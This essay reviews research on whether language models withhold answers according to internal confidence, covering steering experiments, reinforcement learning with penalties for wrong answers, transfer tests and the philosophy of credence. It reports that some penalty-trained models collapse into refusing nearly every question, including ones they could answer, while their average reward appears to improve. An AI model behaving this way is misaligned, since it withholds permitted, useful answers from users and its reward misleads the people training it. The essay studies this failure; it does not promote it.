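The model might be using a cue in the question itself, such as whether it recognizes the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this recognition in Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

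Some features were active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers measured these features at the last token of the name, often before the model had finished reading the question. The features therefore can't be an assessment of an answer the model hasn't produced yet.

The features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, it said it didn't know in response to almost 100% of the questions. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced such replies, while strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

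*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in one of Anthropic's models. The model declines to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress this default. This can go wrong when the name is familiar but the model can't answer the question correctly, as might happen with a question about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

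None of these experiments stated a penalty, but name recognition could explain some of the selectivity in experiments that did. On PopQA, for instance, GPT-5 mini could have withheld mostly wrong answers by declining questions about unfamiliar names, without estimating whether a particular answer was right.

Name recognition and confidence are hard to separate completely, because the unknown-name features also disrupt the part of the model that retrieves facts about the name. An unfamiliar name may therefore lower the model's confidence in its answer as well as trigger "I don't know" directly. In an open model, an experimenter could measure how strongly these features activate on each question and add that measurement to the comparison of predictors. This would test familiarity much better than a Wikipedia search.

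### Questions that seem to have no answer

A model may also abstain because it judges that the question has no answer, not because it doubts its own answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) separated these two reasons in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. He sorted questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those with no definite answer.

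Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they hardly distinguished wrong answers from replies to unanswerable questions. A direction in the models' activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Much of that near-perfect separation came from vocabulary. A simple classifier given only which words a question contained scored 0.87. Wagner therefore turned to real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. On these questions, the activations scored 0.69 to 0.73, the words alone 0.59, and token probabilities 0.50 to 0.58. The activations still contained information that the token probabilities didn't, but far less than the first test suggested.

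This matters for GPT-4o's abstentions because its prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option. Some of its abstentions may reflect doubt that any option was correct, rather than low confidence in its choice among them. However, Wagner did not steer the models along the answerability direction, so his results don't show that models use it when they abstain.

He tested what happens when an instruction tells a model to look for false assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the questions when simply asked to answer. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of the questions that contained a false assumption and 57% of those that didn't. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% and 78% respectively, so it didn't distinguish between the two kinds of question.

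When Wagner used Llama's activations to choose the 35% of questions that came with the instruction, Llama challenged 42% of the false assumptions and only 14% of the sound questions. The activations held useful information about which questions were faulty, but the instruction by itself mostly made the model more likely to object.

### When the reasoning reaches an answer and the output doesn't

Ling and colleagues argue that when the true/false problems gained an "Unknown" option, models often worked out the right answer and then overrode it. They had a separate language model read the written reasoning and judge which conclusion it supported. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points but raised the share of reasoning that didn't support the right answer only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

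But that comparison includes all the problems. When the models chose "Unknown", their reasoning supported the right answer 40.6% of the time and the opposite answer 37.4% of the time. Of the cases where it supported either answer, it supported the right one 52.0% of the time, which is no better than chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning doesn't establish that the models retained the right answer, and they rely on the forced answers instead.

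In more than three quarters of "Unknown" replies, the reasoning supported a definite answer, right or wrong, so the reply doesn't simply reflect inconclusive reasoning. But a model may reach a conclusion and still have good reason to doubt it, particularly after a long chain of steps. The models chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps, although the rate sometimes exceeded 20% even on problems that needed only one to three.

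The evidence from inside the models comes from three versions of OLMo 3 7B. Ling and colleagues used a logit lens, which feeds each layer's activations straight into the model's final output step, to measure how probable the word "Unknown" was at each layer. Adding the option to answer "Unknown" made the word much more probable only in the last 8 of 33 layers, and the increase was largest in the version trained to follow instructions.

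They infer that the earlier layers preserve the right answer, but they point out that they did not test whether those layers favoured "True" or "False". The late rise also fits a model that uses its confidence. Such a model could form an answer and a confidence level in the middle layers, then settle on "Unknown" near the end because its confidence is too low.

### Separating a caution direction from a confidence direction

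Steering can change abstention without targeting confidence. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built three steering directions, mainly in Qwen3 4B, from questions that were ambiguous, named invented things, or asked for something harmful. They paired each question with one that differed only in the relevant phrase. For example, they paired "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about an invented novel, "Starlight Reverie".

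Each direction changed how often the model declined questions of its own type, and some affected the other types too. Before steering, the model's answer to a question about an invented film character expressed uncertainty about who the character was. When Itai and colleagues steered it away from refusing harmful requests, it named a fictitious actress instead. The three directions overlapped modestly, with similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But their effects suggest that they share a component for declining in general, and the direction used to steer Gemma could contain one too.

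An experimenter could build a confidence direction from pairs of questions that offer no way to abstain. The questions in each pair would share a template and use equally familiar names, and the model would answer both correctly, one with high confidence and the other with low. The experimenter would then build a caution direction by asking the same question in stern and in calm wording, with the option to abstain in both prompts. They would keep only questions on which the stern wording didn't change the model's forced-choice confidence, and then remove whatever the two directions had in common.

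The two directions should then have different effects:

| Test | Steering towards low confidence | Steering towards caution |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice with no abstain option | The chosen answer becomes less probable, and P(True) falls | Little change |
| Free choice, comparing the real answers only with one another | The best answer loses ground to the others | The answers keep their proportions |
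| The prompt states the probability that the answer is right | Little change in abstention | Abstention rises |
| Harmful or ambiguous requests | Little change | The model may decline more often |

The test with a stated probability works only if the model relies on that probability, as OLMo 3 did in Moon's experiment. A model that mixes the stated probability with its own estimate could abstain more under either direction.

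For a model that responds to the size of the penalty, the experimenter could also predict at which penalties steering will change its behavior. If steering raises the model's confidence in an answer from 0.70 to 0.85, as measured in a forced choice, the model should start giving that answer at a penalty of 3 but still abstain at a penalty of 9.

If the confidence direction passed these tests and still produced a large change in abstention, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses its confidence. If most of the change came from the caution direction or the shared component, the Gemma result would mainly show that steering can make a model more or less likely to answer.

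## Can training make a model apply its credences to a stated penalty?

Prompted models may respond weakly to the size of a penalty because nobody trained them to combine a scoring rule with a question. Researchers can try to train this in two ways. They can train a separate copy of a model for each penalty, so that one copy always loses 1 point for a mistake and another always loses 10. Or they can train a single model on prompts that each state one of many penalties, and score each reply by the penalty in its prompt.

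Training a single model on many penalties is a better test of whether training can make a model apply its credences to a stated penalty than training a separate copy on each penalty. A copy that lost 10 points for every mistake in training can learn to answer only when its credence is high, and keep doing so whatever penalty a later prompt states. It can therefore learn to abstain well without using the number in the prompt. A single model trained on many penalties has to use that number to do best at all of them.

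### A separate copy for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of the first approach reinforced hesitation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They made the reward for a wrong answer negative and kept 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know".

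Five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, were trained on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each copy then made 16 attempts at each of 2,538 other problems.

| Penalty in training | Break-even probability | Abstained | Wrong | Right among answers given | Zero-penalty copy's accuracy on the declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 34% |
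| 2 | 0.67 | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 75% |

The last column uses the zero-penalty copy's answers in place of forced answers, and counts a problem as declined if the copy abstained on at least half its attempts. The zero-penalty copy got 88.5% of all problems right, so the other copies were declining harder problems than average.

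The published counts also allow a rough check on which answers the model drops as the training penalty rises. The copy trained at a penalty of 5 declined 321 problems, and the one trained at 10 declined 878. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the zero-penalty copy was right on about 87% of the added problems. If the model's credences were fixed and calibrated, this figure would be between 83% and 91%. On the same assumption, the zero-penalty copy was right on about 77% of the problems added between penalties of 2 and 5, where the expected range is 67% to 83%. For those added between 1 and 2, it was right on about 68%, just above the expected range, but that step added only 46 problems. Dropping problems at random would have given 92% or 93% at every step.

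Training therefore seems to have given each copy roughly the right confidence threshold for its own penalty. Prompting alone did not do this for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on medical exam questions. Before training with penalties, the model abstained on 6.6% of the questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 and 5.9% when the stated penalty was 5. Copies trained at those penalties abstained on about 46% and 93%, respectively.

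The training prompts for both sets of questions stated the penalty, but it was the same in every prompt a given copy was trained on, so the training did not require the copy to use it.

### A single model for all penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one copy on all five penalties, drawing one at random for each MATH problem and stating it in the prompt. This copy's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. Another copy, trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, scored slightly better.

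The figure of 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. A model that ignores the stated penalty earns the same average reward as it would if every mistake lost 3.6 points, so training can settle on a single threshold for answering that suits the average. Training also gave little incentive to learn to use the stated penalty, because doing so would have raised the reward only slightly. The copy trained at a penalty of 2 scores about 0.65 points per problem, averaged over the five penalties. Switching to the matching copy for each penalty would raise that by 0.03, to about 0.68.

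In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the gamble experiment, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used the instruction that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, with a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each training example. After up to 60 training steps, the threshold in the prompt made little difference to how often the model abstained or gave a wrong answer on a competition exam. The model abstained too often at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1.

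Any threshold could come up during that training, so the model didn't fail just because the test used unfamiliar numbers. But the experiment was preliminary and short, and a longer one might have gone better.

Wu and colleagues then had a simple program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. The model wrote a confidence c next to each answer and earned 2c − c² if the answer was right and −c² if it was wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when c equals p. The program withheld any answer whose confidence was below the threshold.

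This training made the model's stated confidence much more informative. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a copy trained only to get answers right. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although all the training was on mathematics and the model got only 6% of the SimpleQA questions right. Coverage falls as the threshold rises because the program enforces the threshold, so the result doesn't show that the model can apply a threshold to its own confidence.

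Training a model directly to decide whether to answer can still work better when the penalty is known in advance. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches at a penalty of 10. The copy they trained separately to make this decision got 63% of the MATH problems right and 2.8% wrong, while a model trained to state its confidence, with the threshold applied afterwards, got 43% right and 2.6% wrong.

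### Thresholds missing from the training

Terven and colleagues tested whether a trained model would follow thresholds it had not seen in training. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They also trained a control on the same prompts but always scored it as if the threshold were 0.75, so the number in the prompt did not affect its reward.

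On 2,000 test questions, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in the model whose reward followed the threshold. In the control, it lowered coverage by 2.2 points. The small response to the number therefore can't be credited to the reward. Results at six thresholds on a smaller set of 200 questions show the same pattern:

| Share of questions answered at a threshold of | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
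|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 79% | 78% | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Reward follows the stated threshold | 30% | 31% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| Reward always uses 0.75 | 46% | 47% | 48% | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| Separate answer checker | 46% | 42% | 34% | 19% | 10% | 1% |

Training made the model more cautious in general, and it abstained far more at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong, whereas a model that followed the rule with calibrated credences would get fewer than 5% wrong.

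For the last row, Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer is right, and a program again applied the threshold. Coverage fell from 46% to 1% as the threshold rose, which means that many of the original model's answers had a chance of being right that lay between the lowest and highest thresholds. A lack of such answers is therefore unlikely to be why coverage stayed flat in the other rows.

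Averaged over the two unseen thresholds, the model whose reward changed with the threshold scored better than the control. However, the difference was within the margin of error, and the control scored better in one of the three training runs. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might produce a clearer difference.

### How the size of the penalty can drop out of the reward

These training methods usually draw several replies to the same prompt and compare each reply's reward with the average of the others. Terven and colleagues point out that this can cancel the threshold's effect. Their scoring rule keeps right and wrong answers 1 point apart at every threshold, so if all the replies are answers, subtracting the average leaves the same training signal whatever the threshold is. The threshold affects the signal only when a group includes both answers and abstentions.

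Some methods also divide the rewards by their spread within the group, which removes more of the penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect when the model rarely answers. Suppose a group of eight replies has one wrong answer and seven abstentions. After the division, the wrong answer scores about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, and a right answer in its place would score +2.65. In such groups, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1. With a stated penalty of 4.5, training would encourage answers that have a 50% to 82% chance of being right, all of which should be withheld under the stated rule.

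The penalty's size cancels in the same way in any group that contains only two of the three outcomes. Wu and colleagues used a method of this kind in the run where the threshold had little effect, so the cancellation may be part of the reason.

A worse outcome is a model that stops answering altogether. Che and colleagues analyse a simplified model that answers with probability a. Training shifts its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers often add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but its effect shrinks by the same factor.

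If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it would get right. Soon the model answers so rarely that training can't quickly reverse the change. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training appears to be going well. Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters under such a scoring rule, and within ten steps it stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their proofs apply to simplified models and don't fully cover ordinary language models.

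Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar on logic puzzles. A copy trained at a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. Another, trained at 10, recovered from abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 to abstaining on only 10% by step 300.

Collapse can also be hard to tell from correct caution. On the medical questions, the copy trained at a penalty of 10 abstained 99.6% of the time. Mohamadi and colleagues consider this consistent with the rule, because the break-even probability is 91% and none of their medical copies was that accurate. But that accuracy is an average, and the copy trained at a penalty of 5 answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so some of its answers were probably worth giving at a penalty of 10.

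### Moon's training experiment

Moon avoided these problems by training on examples of the desired replies rather than with rewards. He started from the released version of OLMo 3 7B and 2,276 trivia questions. For each question, he estimated the chance that the model's own answer was right by recalibrating its P(True). In examples that stated a threshold, which was either 0.5 or 0.9, the model answered when this estimate was above the threshold and abstained otherwise. In examples that stated no rule or told the model never to abstain, it always answered.

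Moon tested the result on 1,000 questions and averaged over three training runs:

| Threshold | In the training examples? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

The model should answer the most questions at a threshold of 0.3, but it answered nearly twice as many at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, it withheld 94% to 95% of the right answers whose estimated chance of being right was above the threshold, and it scored no better than a model that never answers.

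On held-out questions, the model answered at roughly the rates it had learned for 0.5 and 0.9. Moon therefore suspects that the model couldn't work out what to do between these two trained values, because 0.9 meant abstaining almost every time (only 3.3% of the examples at 0.9 showed an answer). That may explain the low coverage at 0.6 and 0.75, but not the result at 0.3, which lies outside the trained range.

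The learned abstention also depended on the exact wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions answered at 0.75 from 1% to 93–94%. The same request had also reduced abstention in the untrained models, but much less. When Moon stated the rule as points lost for a mistake, with break-even probabilities from 0.5 to 0.8, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

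### Placebos for a trained model

A placebo prompt tests whether the wording around a penalty is enough to make a model abstain. Training can teach a model new reactions to that wording. After many examples, a model could learn to answer about a third of the questions when the prompt contains "50%" and almost none when it contains "90%", treating each number as a warning of fixed strength without comparing it with the model's credences.

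Keeping the instruction the same but using a threshold the model did not see in training tests whether it compares its credences with the threshold or has only learned how to respond to particular numbers. A model that makes the comparison should handle an unseen threshold of 0.3 as easily as 0.5, but the OLMo 3 model did worse at 0.3.

Moon then trained another version with examples at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it did better. Coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, a threshold not used in training. The share of questions showing a reversal dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. At every unseen threshold, coverage lay between the values at the neighbouring thresholds. The model also scored above zero at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

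The model still failed a test that Moon had set beforehand. At an unseen threshold, its choices should match the training rule applied at that threshold better than the same rule applied at the nearest trained one. They didn't at any unseen threshold. The number of questions the model answered followed the threshold, but its choice of which ones to answer followed it less precisely. Failing this test doesn't prove that the model ignored its credences, because the rule was based on P(True), which may differ from them. The request for brevity again brought the answer rate back up, to 93%. The improvement comes from a single training run that also had 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only cause.

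A model that handles every threshold could still be judging questions by how hard they look. To test this, Moon trained a control version of OLMo 3 on labels from a different model, so the examples showed when that other model should answer. The control's training covered the same task and thresholds, but its labels were not based on what OLMo 3 itself knows.

Two questions from the earlier ten-question example show what the control can detect. OLMo 3's own labels would teach it to answer the question about the obscure village, which it knows well, and to decline the one about the famous film. Another model's labels would probably teach the opposite. Training on its own labels should therefore lead to better choices if a model learns to consult its own credences, but either set should work about equally well if it only learns which questions tend to be hard for language models.

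The OLMo 3 model trained on its own labels chose no better than the control. It beat a policy based on surface features of the question, but not one based on how often other models got each question right. Following a rule he had set in advance, Moon therefore calls what the model learned a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge.

The swapped labels are informative only if the two models fail on different questions. Otherwise, their labels will be nearly identical, and even a model that uses its own credences will show no advantage.

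In the control comparison, Qwen2.5-7B did make better choices when trained on its own labels than when trained on another model's. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, it scored 0.088 points per question after training, compared with −0.054 before. Of its training examples at the 0.9 threshold, 29% showed an answer, so it had much more to learn from at that threshold than OLMo 3 did.

This is the most encouraging evidence that training can make a model apply its own credences, but it comes from one training run and 500 questions. Also, a model that is equally cautious whatever the penalty could score just as well at a single threshold.

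## Would passing these tests show that a model has credences?

Suppose a model passed every test described so far. It withheld its least reliable answers, withheld more answers as the penalty grew, handled penalties that were not in its training, and answered more often when an experimenter raised its confidence by steering. We could then conclude that its abstentions depend on a confidence signal, meaning an internal state that carries information about whether an answer is right and affects whether the model gives it.

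Calling this signal a credence is a further claim. A smoke detector also has an internal state that carries information and affects what it does, but few people would say that it believes the house is on fire. Philosophers disagree about what a credence is, and so about what else the signal would need to count as one.

### Ramsey's traveller

The case for calling the signal a credence goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he proposed measuring a degree of belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who might know the way. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour they would make to ask for directions.

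Suppose reaching the right place is worth r, reaching the wrong one is worth w, and the longest detour worth making costs f. If p is the traveller's degree of belief, going straight on is worth pr + (1 − p)w on average, and asking is worth r − f. These are equal when

p = 1 − f / (r − w).

Chow's threshold has the same form, with the loss from rejecting a case in place of the detour. But Chow starts with a probability and works out when to abstain, while Ramsey infers the probability from the choice. Narrowing down a model's credence from its decisions at several penalties, as described earlier, follows Ramsey's method.

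On Ramsey's account, a state functions as a degree of belief if it ranks a model's answers by likelihood and the model weighs it correctly against the penalty. The model doesn't have to feel anything, because Ramsey didn't think the strength of a belief was a feeling, since people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of.

Ramsey soon changed his mind about the psychology. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript from 1929, he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. Keeling and Street describe a similar divide today. Behaviourists derive credences from consistent choices, so for them a model that passed the tests would be very close to having credences. Mentalists hold that credences are real states that cause choices, so they would also want to know what produced the abstentions.

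Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to language models are mentalists, because their usual evidence is stated confidence and token probabilities, not consistent choices. Tests with stated penalties can supply the missing choices. They also avoid the need to convert token probabilities into credences. To convert the probability of "Yes", a researcher has to decide what to do with the probabilities of "sure", "probably" and "perhaps", and Keeling and Street find no satisfactory rule for doing so.

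### One set of abstentions, many explanations

Choices depend on preferences as well as beliefs, so abstentions alone can't determine a credence. Suppose one model weighs gained and lost points equally, while another is risk-averse and counts every lost point double. Each answers when its odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed the penalty multiplied by the weight it gives to losses. If the risk-averse model's odds are also twice as high for every answer, the two models will make the same choice on every question at every penalty. For example, they will make the same choice about an answer in which the first model has a credence of 0.70 and the risk-averse model has a credence of 0.82.

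Forced answers don't settle which description is correct, since a model could be calibrated or overconfident.

A different bet can tell the two models apart. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe a standard way to find out which of two things a person thinks is more likely. The person chooses between getting a dollar if the first is true and getting a dollar if the second is true. The prize is the same either way, so it doesn't matter how much the person values a dollar. An experimenter could offer a model a choice between 1 point if its answer is right and a 75% chance of 1 point. The model with a credence of 0.70 should choose the 75% chance, and the one with a credence of 0.82 should bet on its answer. Neither option can lose points, so the extra weight on losses has no effect.

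Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets reveal much about language models, which can't receive payment and may not have preferences at all. This is a good reason not to read too much into a failure, since a model that answers when it can only lose points may have credences but not be trying to maximize its score. It is a weaker objection to a success, because a model whose choices consistently followed the stakes would at least have adopted the goal in the prompt. But the experimenter would still have to check that the model pursues the same goal when it gambles and when it answers questions. The models that calculated expected scores for a gamble but not for a science question might treat the two differently.

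### Is an ordering enough?

A model could also pass the abstention tests without having numerical credences. It might only rank its answers from strongest to weakest and have learned how far down the ranking to keep answering at each penalty. Numerical credences also have to obey the rules of probability, so we can use them to make predictions that we couldn't make from a ranking of separate answers.

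Suppose a model thinks that Adam Kalai most likely completed his doctorate in 2002, with 2001 as its second choice. The experimenter asks it to assert or withhold each year at several penalties:

1. It asserts "2002" at a penalty of 1 and withholds it at 1.5, which puts its credence between 0.50 and 0.60.
2. It asserts "2001" at a penalty of 0.4 and withholds it at 0.5, which puts its credence between 0.29 and 0.33.
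3. Kalai can't have finished in both years, so its credence in "2001 or 2002" should be at least 0.79. It should therefore assert "2001 or 2002" at a penalty of 3, where it would withhold either year alone.

The ranking alone doesn't predict the last choice. If the credence in 2001 were 0.05, the order of the two years would be the same, but the model should withhold the combined answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein make this sort of coherence one of their requirements for a belief. They also require that a belief stay the same when reworded and work for negations. They don't require perfect coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

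Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows why the requirement is useful. Other researchers had trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned to detect a feature that correlated with truth in the original statements but wasn't truth itself. A signal that predicts right answers in one quiz could similarly fail on another.

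### Monkeys that can decline a test

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with animals. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, reviews studies in which animals could skip a hard test, including his own 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys. In that experiment, a monkey saw an image and, after a delay, was tested on picking it out from several others. On some trials, before the choices appeared, the monkey could take the test for a chance at a favourite food or decline it for a guaranteed but less desirable food. On the rest, it had to take the test.

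The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the forced ones. If they had declined at random, accuracy would have been the same on both. The experiment compares averages because a monkey that declined a test never revealed what it would have picked. The rewards were also fixed, so the experiment tested whether the monkeys declined selectively, not whether they responded to the size of the reward.

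An animal can learn to avoid certain stimuli, so the monkeys may not have known when they had forgotten. In an earlier study, a dolphin had to distinguish a tone of 2,100 Hz from lower ones and could press a third paddle to skip to an easy trial. It pressed the paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz. Hampton points out that it may just have learned that tones in that range seldom led to a reward. He suggests moving the whole task to higher frequencies. An animal that responds to its own uncertainty should skip the hard trials in the new range immediately, while one that has learned to avoid particular tones would have to learn which new ones to avoid.

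Hampton changed the monkeys' images every day and ran two transfer tests. In one, he showed no image before the delay, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. In the other, he lengthened the delay, and they declined more often. Learned avoidance of particular images can't explain either result. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* mentions the possibility that an animal might instead decline when an image looks complicated or hard to remember. That doesn't explain why the monkeys declined when they saw no image, or why they declined more often after a longer delay.

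A strange situation might make a monkey decline more often, however well it remembers. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* helps with this worry because one of its three transfer tests made remembering easier, and the six monkeys still used the decline option appropriately. However, that option was available at the same time as the test. A monkey with a strong memory might go straight for the right location, while one with a weak memory hesitates long enough to decline instead. Hampton's monkeys had to decide before they saw the choices, which rules out this explanation.

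Hampton (2009) concluded only tentatively that the monkeys were monitoring their own memories, because other explanations might remain. Hampton (2019) wrote that some of what monkeys do in such tests appears to involve introspection.

Philosophers and psychologists have also objected that a monkey could respond to a weak memory without thinking about that memory. This objection matters for whether monkeys know what they know, but much less for whether they have credences, because a low degree of belief that the image was a flower is about the image, not the monkey. A model could likewise have a low credence in "2002" without representing anything about itself.

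### Transfer tests for language models

Declining questions about unfamiliar names would be a model's version of learned avoidance. Moon's swapped labels were one way to test for this. Hampton's transfer tests suggest another way, changing the information the model has while keeping the question the same. An experimenter could give the model a passage about an invented person and ask for her year of birth, deleting the sentence that contains the year in half of the trials. The name is equally unfamiliar in every trial, so a model that abstains based on how hard a question looks should abstain equally often with or without the year.

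The deletion is a fairly easy test, because a model may detect that the passage contains no year. Placing the sentence in a very long document would be closer to Hampton's longer delay. If the model finds the year less reliably in longer documents, it should abstain more as the length increases, particularly when its forced answer is wrong.

Competition between responses could also make a model abstain selectively. Suppose a prompt gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 regardless of the question. A model that always chooses the likeliest reply will then abstain whenever no answer reaches 0.4, without weighing anything against the penalty. If larger penalties happened to raise the probability of "I don't know" by the right amounts, the model would even follow the scoring rule. A behaviourist could accept this as a crude way of having credences. A mentalist might not, and could ask that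 models answer first and decide later whether to submit, as Wu and colleagues had them do.

Even direct intervention in the brain hasn't ended the debate about animals. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes experiments on rodents and monkeys in which inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex changed how well the animals judged their own performance, but not the performance itself. This suggests that the judgment comes from a separate process, but that process could be automatic and learned from rewards. Steering a language model could similarly isolate a confidence signal without showing that the signal is a belief.

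### Would the signal be useful for anything else?

People use the same degree of belief for many purposes. Someone who is 70% sure of a date might bet on it, write "probably 2002", or look it up if that takes only a minute. A signal that affects only abstention in quizzes seems too narrow to count as a credence. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes an evolved artificial neural network that memorizes patterns such as 00001 and can decline a memory test. If the internal state behind that choice were a credence, very simple machines would have credences.

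Herrmann and Levinstein address this with two more requirements. Uniformity means that the same kind of internal state represents truth across subjects. Use means that this state affects the model's output in the way a belief should. For example, an experimenter could alter the activations that represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model treats the statement as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was using that belief to give advice.

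Ramsey's example of the traveller suggests a numerical test for abstention. Suppose a model answers a question at a penalty of 1 and abstains at 3, so its credence p should be between 0.50 and 0.75. In a new task, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and the model can buy the correct answer before replying. Buying is worthwhile if the price is less than 1 − p, so the model should buy at 0.2 points and refuse at 0.6. It should also choose wording that suits a credence in that range. There are already signs that wording and abstention can fail to match, since GPT-5 nano almost never followed its stated confidence when Wang and colleagues set a high penalty.

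A model should also be able to use a belief for opposite goals. Keeling and Street note that a probe could predict which statements are true by reading a model's desires, if those desires happened to be stronger for true statements. To check, an experimenter could show the model its own ten answers from the earlier example and reverse the scoring, so that submitting a wrong answer earns 1 point and submitting a right one loses 1. A model with the credences in that example should now submit only the answers at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A model that merely had a stronger urge to give some answers would keep submitting those.

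### Following an instruction without believing anything

A sceptic could reply that the model is only doing what the prompt says. Its training data includes many descriptions of careful people declining to guess, and it produces what such a person would write. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a common form of this argument, which holds that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. They answer that this confuses what training rewarded with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but humans have many true beliefs because these helped them survive and reproduce.

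The reply shows only that a model could have credences. Imitation is still a plausible explanation when a model abstains on questions that most people would find hard. It is less plausible when the model abstains on questions that it would otherwise get wrong and other models get right, because copying a typical careful person wouldn't produce that pattern. The imitation would have to use information about what this particular model knows.

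A model might still use its confidence to make a decision only when a prompt tells it to. This wouldn't rule out calling that confidence a credence, since many people also fail to act on their doubts until somebody asks how sure they are. But if each new use needed its own instruction or training, there would be little reason to speak of one credence rather than several separate skills.

A confidence signal that works for questions about drug doses may be enough for someone checking drug doses. Anyone who calls that signal a credence is also predicting that a number inferred from the model's abstentions will fit its bets, its wording and how much it will give up for help. If those predictions held for new questions and new instructions, it would be reasonable to say that the model has credences in Ramsey's sense. Someone who thinks that beliefs require consciousness would still disagree,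 whatever the pattern of abstentions.
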